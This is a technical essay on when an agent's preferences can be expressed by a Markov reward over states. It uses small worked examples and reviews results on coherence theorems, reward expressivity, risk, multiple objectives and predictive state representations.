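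- Fixed-state claim: on the state space S₀, the preference P₀ is Markov.

We have just proved the existence claim for all preferences with a utility function. A stronger form is also true, in which one state space, the set of all histories, works for every preference. The fixed-state claim can be false, for example when P₀ is MATCH and S₀ consists of "outside", "room" and "finished".

Similarly, we can fit a polynomial through any finite set of points, provided no point is directly above another. Saying that some measurements lie on a polynomial therefore tells us nothing about them. The claim that they lie on a straight line could be false, and we can use it to predict the next measurement.

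Someone who says that an agent's preferences are state-based without naming a state space makes only the existence claim. People still draw conclusions from it, for example that the agent will want the same thing in the room whichever door it came in by. That follows only if the room is one state, which is a fixed-state claim.

Defining the states with reward makes this mistake easy to miss, because "the coarsest model-irrelevance abstraction" sounds like one particular state space. The abstraction depends on the reward, and here the reward came from the preference. The definition therefore gives a state space S(P) for each preference P, and "P is Markov on S(P)" is true of every P.

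States built from reward can still support a real claim if they come from a different preference. If we build them from PRESS, with the reward on the button, we get one room. MATCH is not Markov on it, so the claim that MATCH is state-based fails. If we build them from MATCH, we get two rooms, and PRESS and DOOR are both Markov on those. The claim becomes empty when we test a preference on states built from that same preference.

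### Why the circle does no harm in planning

Researchers developed these abstractions to solve decision problems that already included a reward, so they had no reason to worry about any of this.

Hutter maps histories to states with a function φ, chosen so that the state and action determine the joint probabilities of the next state and reward. He proves that the smaller problem over these states has the same Q* and best policy as the original, so a planner can solve the smaller problem and use the answer in the original. His examples include games such as chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, where the state only needs to include the position, and bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between gambling machines and only needs to count the results from each.

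The planner and the person describing an agent's preferences both write that the reward depends only on φ(h) and the action, but they have different unknowns. The planner knows the reward and is looking for φ, so if the equation fails, the planner tries another φ. Someone who claims that an agent's preferences are state-based should know φ and be asking about the reward, and the claim is wrong if the equation fails for that φ.

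For the planner, the existence claim means only that some φ will work. How small φ can be and how fast a learner can find it are substantive questions. Insisting on reward-free states would harm planning. In Baisero and Amato's corridor, for example, an agent whose state omitted its load had no reason to cross to the other end. But it is a mistake to present states that a planner fitted to an agent's reward as evidence that the agent cares only about the state of the world.

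### Snapshots, and never coming back to the same one

Shah's post criticises an argument that uses the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to conclude that highly capable AI systems must pursue goals. In the comments, Shah says that the theorem works for any set of outcomes, whether world states or histories, so restricting it to world states is an added assumption that comes from intuition. He also doubts that this restriction would rescue the argument, unless the states are so coarse that they record only what humans care about.

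In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) compares two ways to interpret an agent's choices. The first treats outcomes as snapshots of the world at an instant, so a single value for each snapshot, together with the Bellman equation, has to account for everything the agent does. The second treats outcomes as complete trajectories of the world, so no choices could ever show that the agent is incoherent.

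His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are snapshots, the traveller seems incoherent, having paid $150 to end up where they started, but if outcomes are trajectories, the traveller may like round trips.

Ngo doesn't think we should insist that states be snapshots, because that would exclude reasonable goals. An author might want their book to be so timeless that somebody reads it every year for a thousand years, and the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to tell whether that has happened. Ngo credits Shah with the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish, and who would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. So an agent that is not state-based on the natural states need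 not be confused.

Ngo argues that insisting on snapshots would not work anyway, because the traveller never returns to the same one. By the end of the trip the traveller is older, perhaps sunburned, and has new memories, and the sun has moved. If F is San Francisco at the start and F′ is San Francisco at the end, then going from F to F′ through two other cities is not a cycle, so it reveals no inconsistency. No sequence of choices could reveal one, since each choice is between new snapshots. We can't dismiss the sunburn and the memories as irrelevant, because no coherence theorem prevents an agent from caring about them.

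This objection can also apply to states defined without reward. A snapshot is one such state, defined before anyone asks about preferences, but if it is detailed enough, saying that an agent has preferences over snapshots still rules out nothing we could observe. States defined only by observations have the same problem when the agent can always see a clock, because the predicted clock readings then differ at every moment and no state recurs. For "preferences over states" to make a real claim about an agent, the definition of state must leave out reward, and different histories must sometimes lead to the same state.

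Ngo considers an even more extreme version in a footnote. The laws of physics appear to be reversible, so the exact present state of the universe contains enough information to work out the past, including whether anyone read the book in a given year. With states this detailed, MATCH is Markov in any real building, since the air in the room would be arranged differently after each door. Ngo thinks expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics, and he points out that if they did, preferences over states would be as unrestricted as preferences over trajectories.

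There is a good reason to include some of the traveller's memories in the state. Ngo notes that an agent may go from a good place to a bad one and back just to gain information, which would look incoherent if the state left out its memories. Observation-only states already handle this case, because information that changes what the agent can predict puts it in a new state. In the plain building, remembering which door the traveller used doesn't change its predictions, so that memory doesn't put it in a new state.

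Ngo later added a note at the top of the post saying he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, although he stands by the post's general argument. He doesn't say why he lost confidence. The argument about F and F′ hardly depends on the definitions, since it requires only that sufficiently detailed states never recur.

### Values that are far away

John Wentworth's toy coherence theorem, from 2024, is the best-known attempt to show that the argument from coherence has content. It puts value only on the final state of a deterministic world. The proof works backwards, with each earlier state worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it. Suppose that from either of two different states at the same time step, the agent can go next to A or B. If an optimal policy goes to A from one and to B from the other, A must be worth at least as much as B and B at least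 as much as A, so they are worth the same. The final states the policy reaches from A and B are then also worth the same. If such equalities link all the final states, every final state has the same value and the policy reveals no preference among them.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the theorem is trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and the graph of states is a tree. Only one path then leads to each final state, so any path is the best way to reach the state where it ends. Wentworth replied that this was "technically correct".

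Full histories form a tree, since each has exactly one predecessor. Two different histories of the same length have no continuation in common, so the situation the proof requires, in which A and B can both be reached from either history, never occurs. The policy is optimal if we assign 1 to the final history it reaches and 0 to every other. The same holds for a reward-defined state space to the extent that it keeps paths apart. This is why the first section's argument that the agent must value the building's two endings equally fails once we split the room by door.

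Another commenter asked whether a later state could include a copy of an earlier one, which would turn a goal about the past into a goal about the final state. Wentworth answered that the theorem extends to rewards at several times, but is informative only if there are long stretches with no reward. He compares this to electric fields. If charges can be placed freely, any field is possible, so observing one can't refute anything, but in a vacuum the possible fields are far more limited. Similarly, in his account, coherence limits what an agent does far from the things it cares about.

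This is a fixed-state claim that also restricts where the reward may go, and it doesn't conflict with Shah's argument. Wentworth thinks the utility functions that fit most systems are short-sighted and depend on details close to the system itself, while a system that steers distant parts of the world must be a utility maximiser in a stronger sense. Whether a given agent steers distant parts of the world depends on that agent, and can't be determined from the theorem or the choice of states.

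### Whether the description is any shorter

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object maximises some utility function. He proposes asking instead whether modelling a system as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it, either because it saves time or because it gives the shortest program that predicts the behaviour.

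Shah described a robot that only twitches. To predict it, we could write a program that repeatedly prints "twitch". We could also write one that models the whole world, considers every alternative, and picks the action with the highest utility, where utility is 1 for whatever the robot's twitching actually causes. The longer program predicts nothing that the shorter one doesn't. Fernandez compares the utility explanation to saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

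Shah replied that the test is too broad if its purpose is to identify dangerous systems. Many people without technical training find it easiest to predict a laptop's behavior by supposing that it wants something, but they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Another problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, although for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed number of symbols.

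Shah's objection is about danger, so we can still use the test for a narrower purpose, to tell when a state-based description of an agent explains anything. To use the two Q*-blocks of the prime-number agent, we have to assign each history to its block by checking whether the step number is prime. That rule is the agent's whole policy, so once we have written down the state space, nothing remains for the reward to explain. By contrast, the walker's policy for getting home on a map of 100 by 100 squares is a list of 10,000 directions, while a state-based description needs only the map and the location of her home. We could also use that description to predict what she will do if someone closes a road.

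## What the claim excludes once the states are fixed in advance

If we choose the states before looking at an agent's preferences, the claim that those preferences are state-based can be false, as it is for MATCH on the three states "outside", "room" and "finished". A Markov reward on these states comes down to four numbers: l and r for entering by the left and the right door, and p and w for pressing and waiting in the room. The utility of a trajectory is the sum of two of them, so

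U(left, press) + U(right, wait) = l + p + r + w = U(left, wait) + U(right, press)

For MATCH, the sum on the left is 2 and the sum on the right is 0. We may replace U with aU + b for any positive a, but the sums are then 2a + 2b and 2b, which still differ. Discounting multiplies p and w by the same γ on both sides. So no Markov reward on these states represents MATCH.

For PRESS and DOOR, both sums are 1, and the reward for entering on the left still expresses DOOR. So caring about the past breaks the Markov condition only if the past changes how much the agent prefers one continuation to another.

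We can test whether an agent satisfies the equation by offering it a choice between two coin flips. In the first, heads means "left, then press" and tails means "right, then wait". In the second, heads means "left, then wait" and tails means "right, then press". Both give each door and each action in the room a probability of one half, so an agent with a Markov preference on the three states must be indifferent between them. An agent with MATCH would strictly prefer the first.

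The same rule applies in any environment with fixed states. If two trajectories reach the same state after the same number of steps, swapping what follows must leave the sum of their utilities unchanged. The walker who wants to come home by a different path breaks this rule if her state is only her location. Going out by the river and back by the road has utility 1, and so does going out by the road and back by the river. Swapping the return journeys gives two trajectories with utility 0, so the sum falls from 2 to 0.

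### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind for an agent, in an environment whose states are already given:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses it if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
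- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Their main counterexample has the same structure as MATCH, with two states and two actions in each. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Adding up the values as above shows that these two policies can't both beat the other two. A more natural example is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction it is. In their company post, Abel and colleagues use the task of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The right move from a square then depends on which way the agent was already going.

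Another of their counterexamples is less of a problem for state-based preferences. Its one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable policy only in the action it takes in a state that neither reaches. The two policies produce the same trajectories, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that the agent ranks policies by the histories they produce.

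Expressing an ordering of trajectories is easier than expressing a preference over gambles. Suppose the utilities of "left, press", "left, wait", "right, press" and "right, wait" are 10, 2, 1 and 0. A reward of 2 for the left door and 1 for pressing gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the right order. But 10 + 0 is not 2 + 1, so the preference over gambles is not Markov.

There is also a more lenient way to express a set of acceptable policies, in which they may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to go right and wait. A reward of 1 for the left door and 1 for pressing then gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0. The strict version is impossible here, because if three of the four values are equal, the equation forces the fourth to equal them too. With one room, the building has four policies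 and therefore 15 possible sets:

| Acceptable policies | Number of sets | Expressible, strict version | Expressible, lenient version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 13 |

Only two sets fail even the lenient version: MATCH and its opposite, which is to wait after the left door and press after the right.

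### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task or establish that there is none. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The value of the policy is

V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum is over all states and actions. We can compute ρ from the environment, so V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality. A linear program then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin. If the largest margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. Without the margin, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy every requirement of the form "at least as good as".

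The formula also implies that two ways of behaving with the same ρ have the same value under every Markov reward. This includes the two coin flips, which have the same ρ because they differ only in which door goes with which action in the room.

For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. To see why this is enough, suppose every acceptable policy beats every neighbour. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change raising the value. A path that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the set, because it would have to step onto a neighbour and lower the value, so some optimal policy is acceptable. A path from an unacceptable policy to that optimal one must include a neighbour,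 possibly as its starting point. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, and so worse than every acceptable policy.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can take infinitely many values. If a reward can only be 0 or 1, the problem for policy orderings is NP-hard.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the algorithm on each set. The default environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and the default task had two acceptable policies. They then varied, one at a time, the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The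 lenient version expressed clearly more tasks than the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and, most strikingly, as those policies became more different. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

If two policies are both optimal and differ in at least two states, some third policy is optimal too. If both policies reach all the states where they differ, a policy that copies one of them in some of those states and the other in the rest is also optimal, because it takes a best action wherever it goes. If one of them never reaches one of those states, changing its action there doesn't affect its return. So in the strict version, a set of exactly two policies is expressible only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs from 8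 others in a single state, so at most one in ten randomly chosen pairs is expressible. The argument works for any transition probabilities and any discount factor, and Abel and colleagues prove that changing either of these doesn't make their main counterexample expressible.

### The axioms at the boundary

Other work looks for the exact conditions under which a preference has a Markov reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from preferences over gambles on finite trajectories that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and then add further ones. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, let L and M be gambles over trajectories that start from s, and write τ·L for τ followed by L. The sign ≿ means "is at least as good as". Memorylessness is the condition that, for all such τ, L and M,

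τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

They prove that it holds exactly when some utility function has the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

Here t is a single step followed by the trajectory τ, r(t) is the reward for the step, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies everything after it. In an ordinary undiscounted MDP, every m(t) is 1. To get that, we need a stronger condition called additivity. For any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, any gambles N and K, and any probability q,

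q(τ₁·L) + (1 − q)N ≿ q(τ₁·M) + (1 − q)K

if and only if

q(τ₂·L) + (1 − q)N ≿ q(τ₂·M) + (1 − q)K

Additivity implies that the agent is indifferent between the two coin flips. Take q = ½, and let τ₁ be "left", τ₂ "right", L "press" and M "wait". Let N be "right, then wait" and K "right, then press". The second comparison is then between a gamble and itself, so it holds in both directions. The first comparison, which is between the two coin flips, must therefore hold in both directions too.

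MATCH violates memorylessness when the room is one state. An agent that started in the room would prefer pressing, prefer waiting, or be indifferent, and each of these contradicts what it wants after at least one of the doors. With two rooms, each reached by only one door, the condition no longer links what the agent wants after one door to what it wants after the other, so MATCH satisfies it.

Some preferences satisfy memorylessness but not additivity, which places them between MATCH and the ordinary MDP. Suppose an agent wants to press regardless of which door it used, but cares half as much after the right door. Pressing then has utility 1 after the left door and ½ after the right, and waiting has utility 0. A multiplier of ½ on the step through the right door represents these preferences. No additive reward does, because it would make the difference in utility between pressing and waiting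 the same after both doors. The agent's best action in the room is still to press, whichever door it used. In general, under memorylessness some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined value.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also define path-obliviousness, which is stronger than additivity. Under this condition, the utility of a trajectory is φ(s′) − φ(s), where s is the state in which it starts, s′ is the state in which it ends, and φ is some function of the state. This is perhaps the most literal reading of "preferences over states". DOOR does not satisfy it, because both doors lead from outside to the room and only one of them has value. The next table covers the four preferences on the states "outside", "room", "button in" and "button out":

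| Condition | PRESS | DOOR | Pressing matters half as much after the right door | MATCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorylessness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Additivity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Path-obliviousness | Yes | No | No | No |

The fifth condition that Bowling and colleagues add to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four is called temporal γ-indifference. A step t is now a pair of an observation and an action, and A and B are gambles over histories. Each step has its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the condition requires the agent to be indifferent (~) between two mixtures:

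1/(γ(t) + 1) (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) B ~ 1/(γ(t) + 1) (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) A

If we write this in terms of utilities and multiply by γ(t) + 1, it becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

The five conditions hold exactly when some reward r(t) and discount γ(t) satisfy u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Putting the step t in front of two gambles must then multiply the difference in their expected utility by γ(t), whatever the gambles are. When γ(t) = 1, the agent is indifferent to which of two equally likely histories the extra step delays.

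In the plain building, let A be pressing in the room and B waiting there. Under MATCH, if t is entering by the left door, the left-hand side is 1, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If t is entering by the right door, the left-hand side is −1, so u(A) must be less than u(B), and no utility function can satisfy both requirements. In the painted building, pressing in a red room and pressing in a blue room are different steps, so the requirements don't conflict and MATCH satisfies the condition.

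Bowling and colleagues prove that their condition with γ(t) = 1 is equivalent to additivity, and that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. The second equivalence, however, needs γ(t) to be positive, because after a step with γ(t) = 0 the agent is indifferent between all continuations, even those it would otherwise rank.

They also extend their result to rewards from a designer who may observe more than the agent does. MATCH passes if the designer records the door, but recording the door in order to fit MATCH only repeats the last section's construction.

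### Work and play

A preference can violate memorylessness even if every part of it is Markov. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with only one state, where an agent chooses between work and play at every step, forever. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

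| Plan | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

If we count steps from t = 0, playing instead of working at step t changes the total by

0.5 × 0.5ᵗ − 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ

This is +0.2 at t = 0, −0.02 at t = 1 and negative at every later step, so the best plan is to play exactly once, at the start. But an agent that recalculates at each step always finds that it should play now and work from the next step on, so it plays forever and gets 1.00.

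No Markov reward on the single state ranks plans the way the sum does. If play has a higher reward than work, always playing is best, and if it has a lower reward, always working is best. If the rewards are equal, every plan has the same value. In none of these cases is "play once, then always work" the only best plan. The sum also violates memorylessness. At the start, the agent prefers "play once, then always work" to "always work", but after one step of play its preference reverses.

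Pitis proves that adding objectives with different discount factors gives an objective that is not Markov. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, if the combined preference is indifferent whenever all the individual ones are. Suppose two plans start tomorrow and differ in value by Δ for objective 1 and by nothing for objective 2. Seen from today, the difference is γ₁Δ for objective 1, so it is w₁γ₁Δ in the sum. If the sum obeyed a Bellman equation with its own discount factor γ, the difference would be γw₁Δ, so γ = γ₁. Exchanging the objectives gives γ = γ₂, which is impossible if γ₁ and γ₂ differ. When they are equal, the sum is Markov.

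Pitis repairs the sum by including each objective's current weight in the state. Each step multiplies that weight by the objective's own discount factor divided by the combined one. If the combined discount factor is 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1, while the weight of play falls from 1 to 0.56 to 0.31. So the reward for work is always 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 to 0.28 to 0.15. The agent plays once and then works, and its reward now depends only on the enlarged state and the action.

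Pitis describes this as keeping track of past play. But in this example, the weight of play falls by the same factor whether the agent plays or works, so the memory only counts steps. An agent that worked at the first step should also work at the second, because working, then playing, then always working is worth 2.98, slightly less than always working. If the agent could see a clock, its preference would be Markov relative to its observations without any repair. The added numbers record the agent's past actions only if the discount factors depend on the action.

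The repaired agent forever follows the plan that was best at the first step. Pitis doubts this is right when preferences change or later generations have a stake, and suggests gradually reducing the influence of earlier preferences.

### Risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a ranking of all policies. They note that if a task were only a single best policy, Markov rewards could express any deterministic policy on the given states, as in Shah's construction.

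A risk-averse agent might maximise the expected value of f(G), where G is the return (the total reward discounted by γ) and f is concave, so each extra unit of return adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward has f(G) as its return when f is one of the usual risk-averse functions, such as the logarithm.

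The reason is the same as for MATCH. Suppose an agent collects 0 or 1 and then, in the same state, collects 0 or 1 again, without discounting. Additive rewards would require f(2) + f(0) = 2f(1), but for a strictly concave f the left-hand side is smaller. The utility f(G) still satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so adding the running total to the state makes it Markov. (With discounting, the state also needs the step number.)

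Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but some such condition is necessary. Suppose γ = 0.1 and there is one state with three actions. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 rank all sequences in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, because the first difference between two sequences outweighs all later differences combined. Yet neither return is a rescaled version of the other.

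They also point out an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. In these environments, f(G) can be the return of a Markov reward for any f. This is the existence claim in another form, because each state in a tree already determines the whole history.

One risk-averse function needs no extra memory if each step can have its own discount. Let f(G) = 1 − e^(−αG), with α positive and no discounting inside G. If the current reward is r and the later rewards add up to G′, then

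1 − e^(−α(r + G′)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) (1 − e^(−αG′))

This has Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's form, with a multiplier of e^(−αr). If rewards are never negative, the multiplier is at most 1, so it also fits Bowling and colleagues' form. Whether such an agent counts as state-based therefore depends on whether the definition requires a fixed discount factor.

Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty on variance. Chance gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. They say that a larger state overcomes the problem, and for the best policy it does. But a variance penalty violates independence, as the last section showed, so no reward on any set of states reproduces the whole ranking.

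### Several objectives

An agent with several reward functions needs a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward reproduces the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards. This excludes, for example, ranking policies by their lowest expected total reward, unless the same reward function gives the lowest total for every policy. It also excludes ranking by one reward function and using another only to break ties, unless the two never really compete.

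A larger state doesn't help when an agent ranks policies by their lowest expected total. Suppose one policy has expected totals of 1 and 0 for two objectives, and another has 0 and 1. The lowest is 0 for both, so the agent is indifferent between them. But a coin flip between them has expected totals of ½ and ½, so the agent prefers it to either policy. This violates independence, so no utility over histories represents the ranking. If the agent instead ranked policies by the expected value of the lower total in each run, it would have a utility over histories, and its preference would be Markov on states that record both totals.

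We could also keep several rewards instead of combining them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards characterises it. For MATCH with one room, let one reward give 1 for the left door and 1 for waiting, and the other give 1 for the right door and 1 for pressing. "Left, then press" and "right, then wait" each score 1 on both rewards, while the other two policies score 2 on one and 0 on the other. If a policy is acceptable when it scores at least 1 on both, the acceptable policies are MATCH's two. So if an agent may have several rewards with a minimum score for each, no set of deterministic policies can count against the claim that its rewards are Markov. The claim excludes something again when policies can be random, because a coin flip between the two unacceptable policies also averages 1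 on both rewards.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the conditions that Markov rewards, like any expected utility, impose on preferences. Completeness rules out goals that an agent cannot compare, and independence rules out some attitudes to risk. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that an agent can have an optimal policy without meeting these conditions. In one example, the agent ranks any plan with some chance of an unacceptable event below every plan with none. Among the risky plans, only the probability of the event matters. The agent may prefer one safe plan to another, but it becomes indifferent between them when each is mixed half and half with the event. No reward can express these preferences, even one that depends on the entire history, but optimal policies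 still exist.

### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what is possible and not only what happens, such as always being able to return to the start. In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can express such a task by penalising every state with no way back. But they prove that no single reward expresses it in all environments, unless the task makes no real use of the transition probabilities. Someone who wants an ordinary reward for such a task therefore has to know the environment first.

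Recording more of the history does not solve this. Suppose an agent enters the room and stays there without ever trying the door. Its history is the same whether or not the door has locked behind it, but it has followed the instruction in only one of those cases. For a similar reason, Pitis doubts that preferences should start from trajectories, since people often consider what else could have happened when they judge how things went.

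Abel and colleagues also have a result about using one reward in several environments. In the first environment of their example, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2, which keeps the agent in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second. No reward that depends only on the state works in both, but a reward of 1 for taking the prescribed action does. That reward would not help with the locked door, because entering the room is the same action in both buildings.

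Observation-only predictive states do distinguish the two buildings, because they include the probability of seeing the street after trying the door, even if the agent never tries it. If we treat states from different buildings as the same exactly when all their predictions agree, the room with a locked door and the room with an open one are different states. Then, as long as the agent can recognise the street, a single reward works in every building by penalising every state from which the agent has no chance of seeing the street again.

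## Whether reward is a signal in the world or a description of what the agent wants

Defining states by observations alone excludes reward only if reward is not itself an observation, and much of reinforcement learning treats reward as something the agent perceives. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, describes agents that cycle through observations, actions and rewards. If reward counts as an observation, predicting future observations includes predicting future rewards. Under MATCH, "left" and "right" then have different futures, so the room splits into two states and the definition of state depends on reward again.

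How we may define "state" depends on what "reward" refers to. Reward could be a signal in the world, such as a number on a screen. It could also be a number that a theorist derives from the agent's preferences, as in Bowling and colleagues' formula, where reward is a change in utility.

### MATCH with and without a scoreboard

Suppose a scoreboard in the room stays blank until the agent acts, then shows 1 if the agent pressed after the left door or waited after the right, and 0 otherwise. The test "press, then see 1" has probability 1 after "left" and 0 after "right", so the room has two predictive states and MATCH is Markov relative to them.

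We can get this result without knowing what the agent wants. For the board to work, something in the building has to register which door opened, perhaps a wire running from the left door to the wall. The wire affects what anyone in the room will see, so a description of the room that left it out would lead to wrong predictions. An agent with PRESS doesn't care about the board, but it gets two rooms as well.

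If the theorist writes each agent's reward into its list of observations, without the board and the wire, MATCH still gets two rooms but PRESS gets one, although the two agents are in the same building.

| | PRESS | DOOR | MATCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scoreboard, real observations only | One | One | One |
| Scoreboard, real observations only | Two | Two | Two |
| No scoreboard, the agent's own reward listed as an observation | One | Two | Two |

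(DOOR gets two rooms in the last row even if its reward comes at the door, because the state includes the current observation, and that would now be "room, 1" or "room, 0".)

We can tell the two kinds of reward apart by changing what the agent wants while keeping the environment fixed. If the reward readings change too, they describe the preference, and listing them as observations assumes that the preference is state-based. If they stay the same, they come from something in the environment and belong in the state whatever the agent wants.

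The same reward can be a signal to one agent and a description of what another wants. When Alice sends Bob rewards for MATCH, in the setup of Abel and colleagues, they are part of Bob's environment, and he needs to know two rooms to predict them even if he doesn't care about them. Alice's preference is still not Markov relative to the building without her messages.

### What an agent learns from seeing its reward

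Baisero and Amato object on practical grounds to making reward observable, as some earlier researchers did to add rewards to predictive models. They write that rewards in partially observable problems are "a construct meant to rank agent behaviors", unlike states and observations, which are part of the environment. Rewards are often available during training but not when the agent is in use. An agent that sees its rewards can also use them as evidence about the hidden state, which the original problem did not allow.

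An example in Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) lets us calculate how much this evidence can be worth. The starting state gives a reward of ½, a good state gives 1 and a bad state gives 0. One of two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. The agent thinks each action is equally likely to be the one that leads to the good state, and it sees the same thing at every step.

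With γ = 0.9, the expected totals are:

| Agent | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never sees its reward | 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) | 5.00 |
| Sees its reward | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) | 9.05 |
| Knows from the start which action is good | 0.5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) | 9.50 |

Adding the reward to the agent's observations lets it learn the answer after one guess. Without the reward, no agent could ever learn it.

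Kosoy also considers a reward that gives the agent no new evidence. This "perceived effective reward" is the expected value of the true reward given the agent's history, which in the example is always ½. Kosoy shows that substituting it for the true reward leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged but changes the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of an agent that knew the environment from the start. The regret is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 with the true reward and zero with the perceived reward, because the better-informed agent then also gets ½ at every step.

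Under MATCH, the true reward and the perceived reward are the same, because the agent knows which door it used. Including the reward in its observations therefore gives it no new information, but it still splits the room into more than one state.

### Predicting rewards without showing them

Baisero and Amato keep the reward out of the observations and put it in the state. Each entry in their reward-predictive state is the value of what they call an intent, which is a test q followed by one more action z. After history h, the intent has the value

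r(qz | h) = p(q | h) × R(hq, z)

This value is the probability of the observations in q times the expected reward for taking z afterwards. When z is a dummy action, which the agent can't take and which always has a reward of 1, the value is just p(q | h), so the same formula covers ordinary predictions. As with core tests, a limited set of core intents determines the values of all other intents, and the set never needs to be larger than the number of hidden states.

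For the building, we only need to consider one intent, the empty test followed by "press". Under MATCH, its value is 1 after "left" and 0 after "right", which makes two rooms. Under PRESS, its value is 1 after both, and no other intent separates them. These states can represent the rewards of any finite POMDP, so if we build them using a preference's reward, that preference will always be Markov relative to them.

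The reason to accept this is that a planner may need it. Some rewards are not weighted sums of the core tests' probabilities, and some are not functions of the predictive state at all. For example, if the environment only ever produces one observation, every test has probability 1, so the predictive state never changes, but the reward may still depend on the agent's past actions.

An exact weighted sum was impossible in 8 of the 63 standard problems that Baisero and Amato checked, including the corridor with the load. They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and scored it by the true reward and by the closest reward that ordinary predictive states allow:

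| Policy in the corridor | Score by the true reward | Score by the closest approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Best for the approximation | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Best for the true reward | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| From reward-predictive states | 4.5 | 2.6 |

The approximation gives a reward of ½ for every step spent at either end. With the problem's discount factor of 0.95, standing there forever is worth up to ½ / (1 − 0.95) = 10, so the planner that used the approximation did worse than random behaviour on the real task. Six of the eight problems could feasibly be solved, and the approximation led to a worse policy in five of them.

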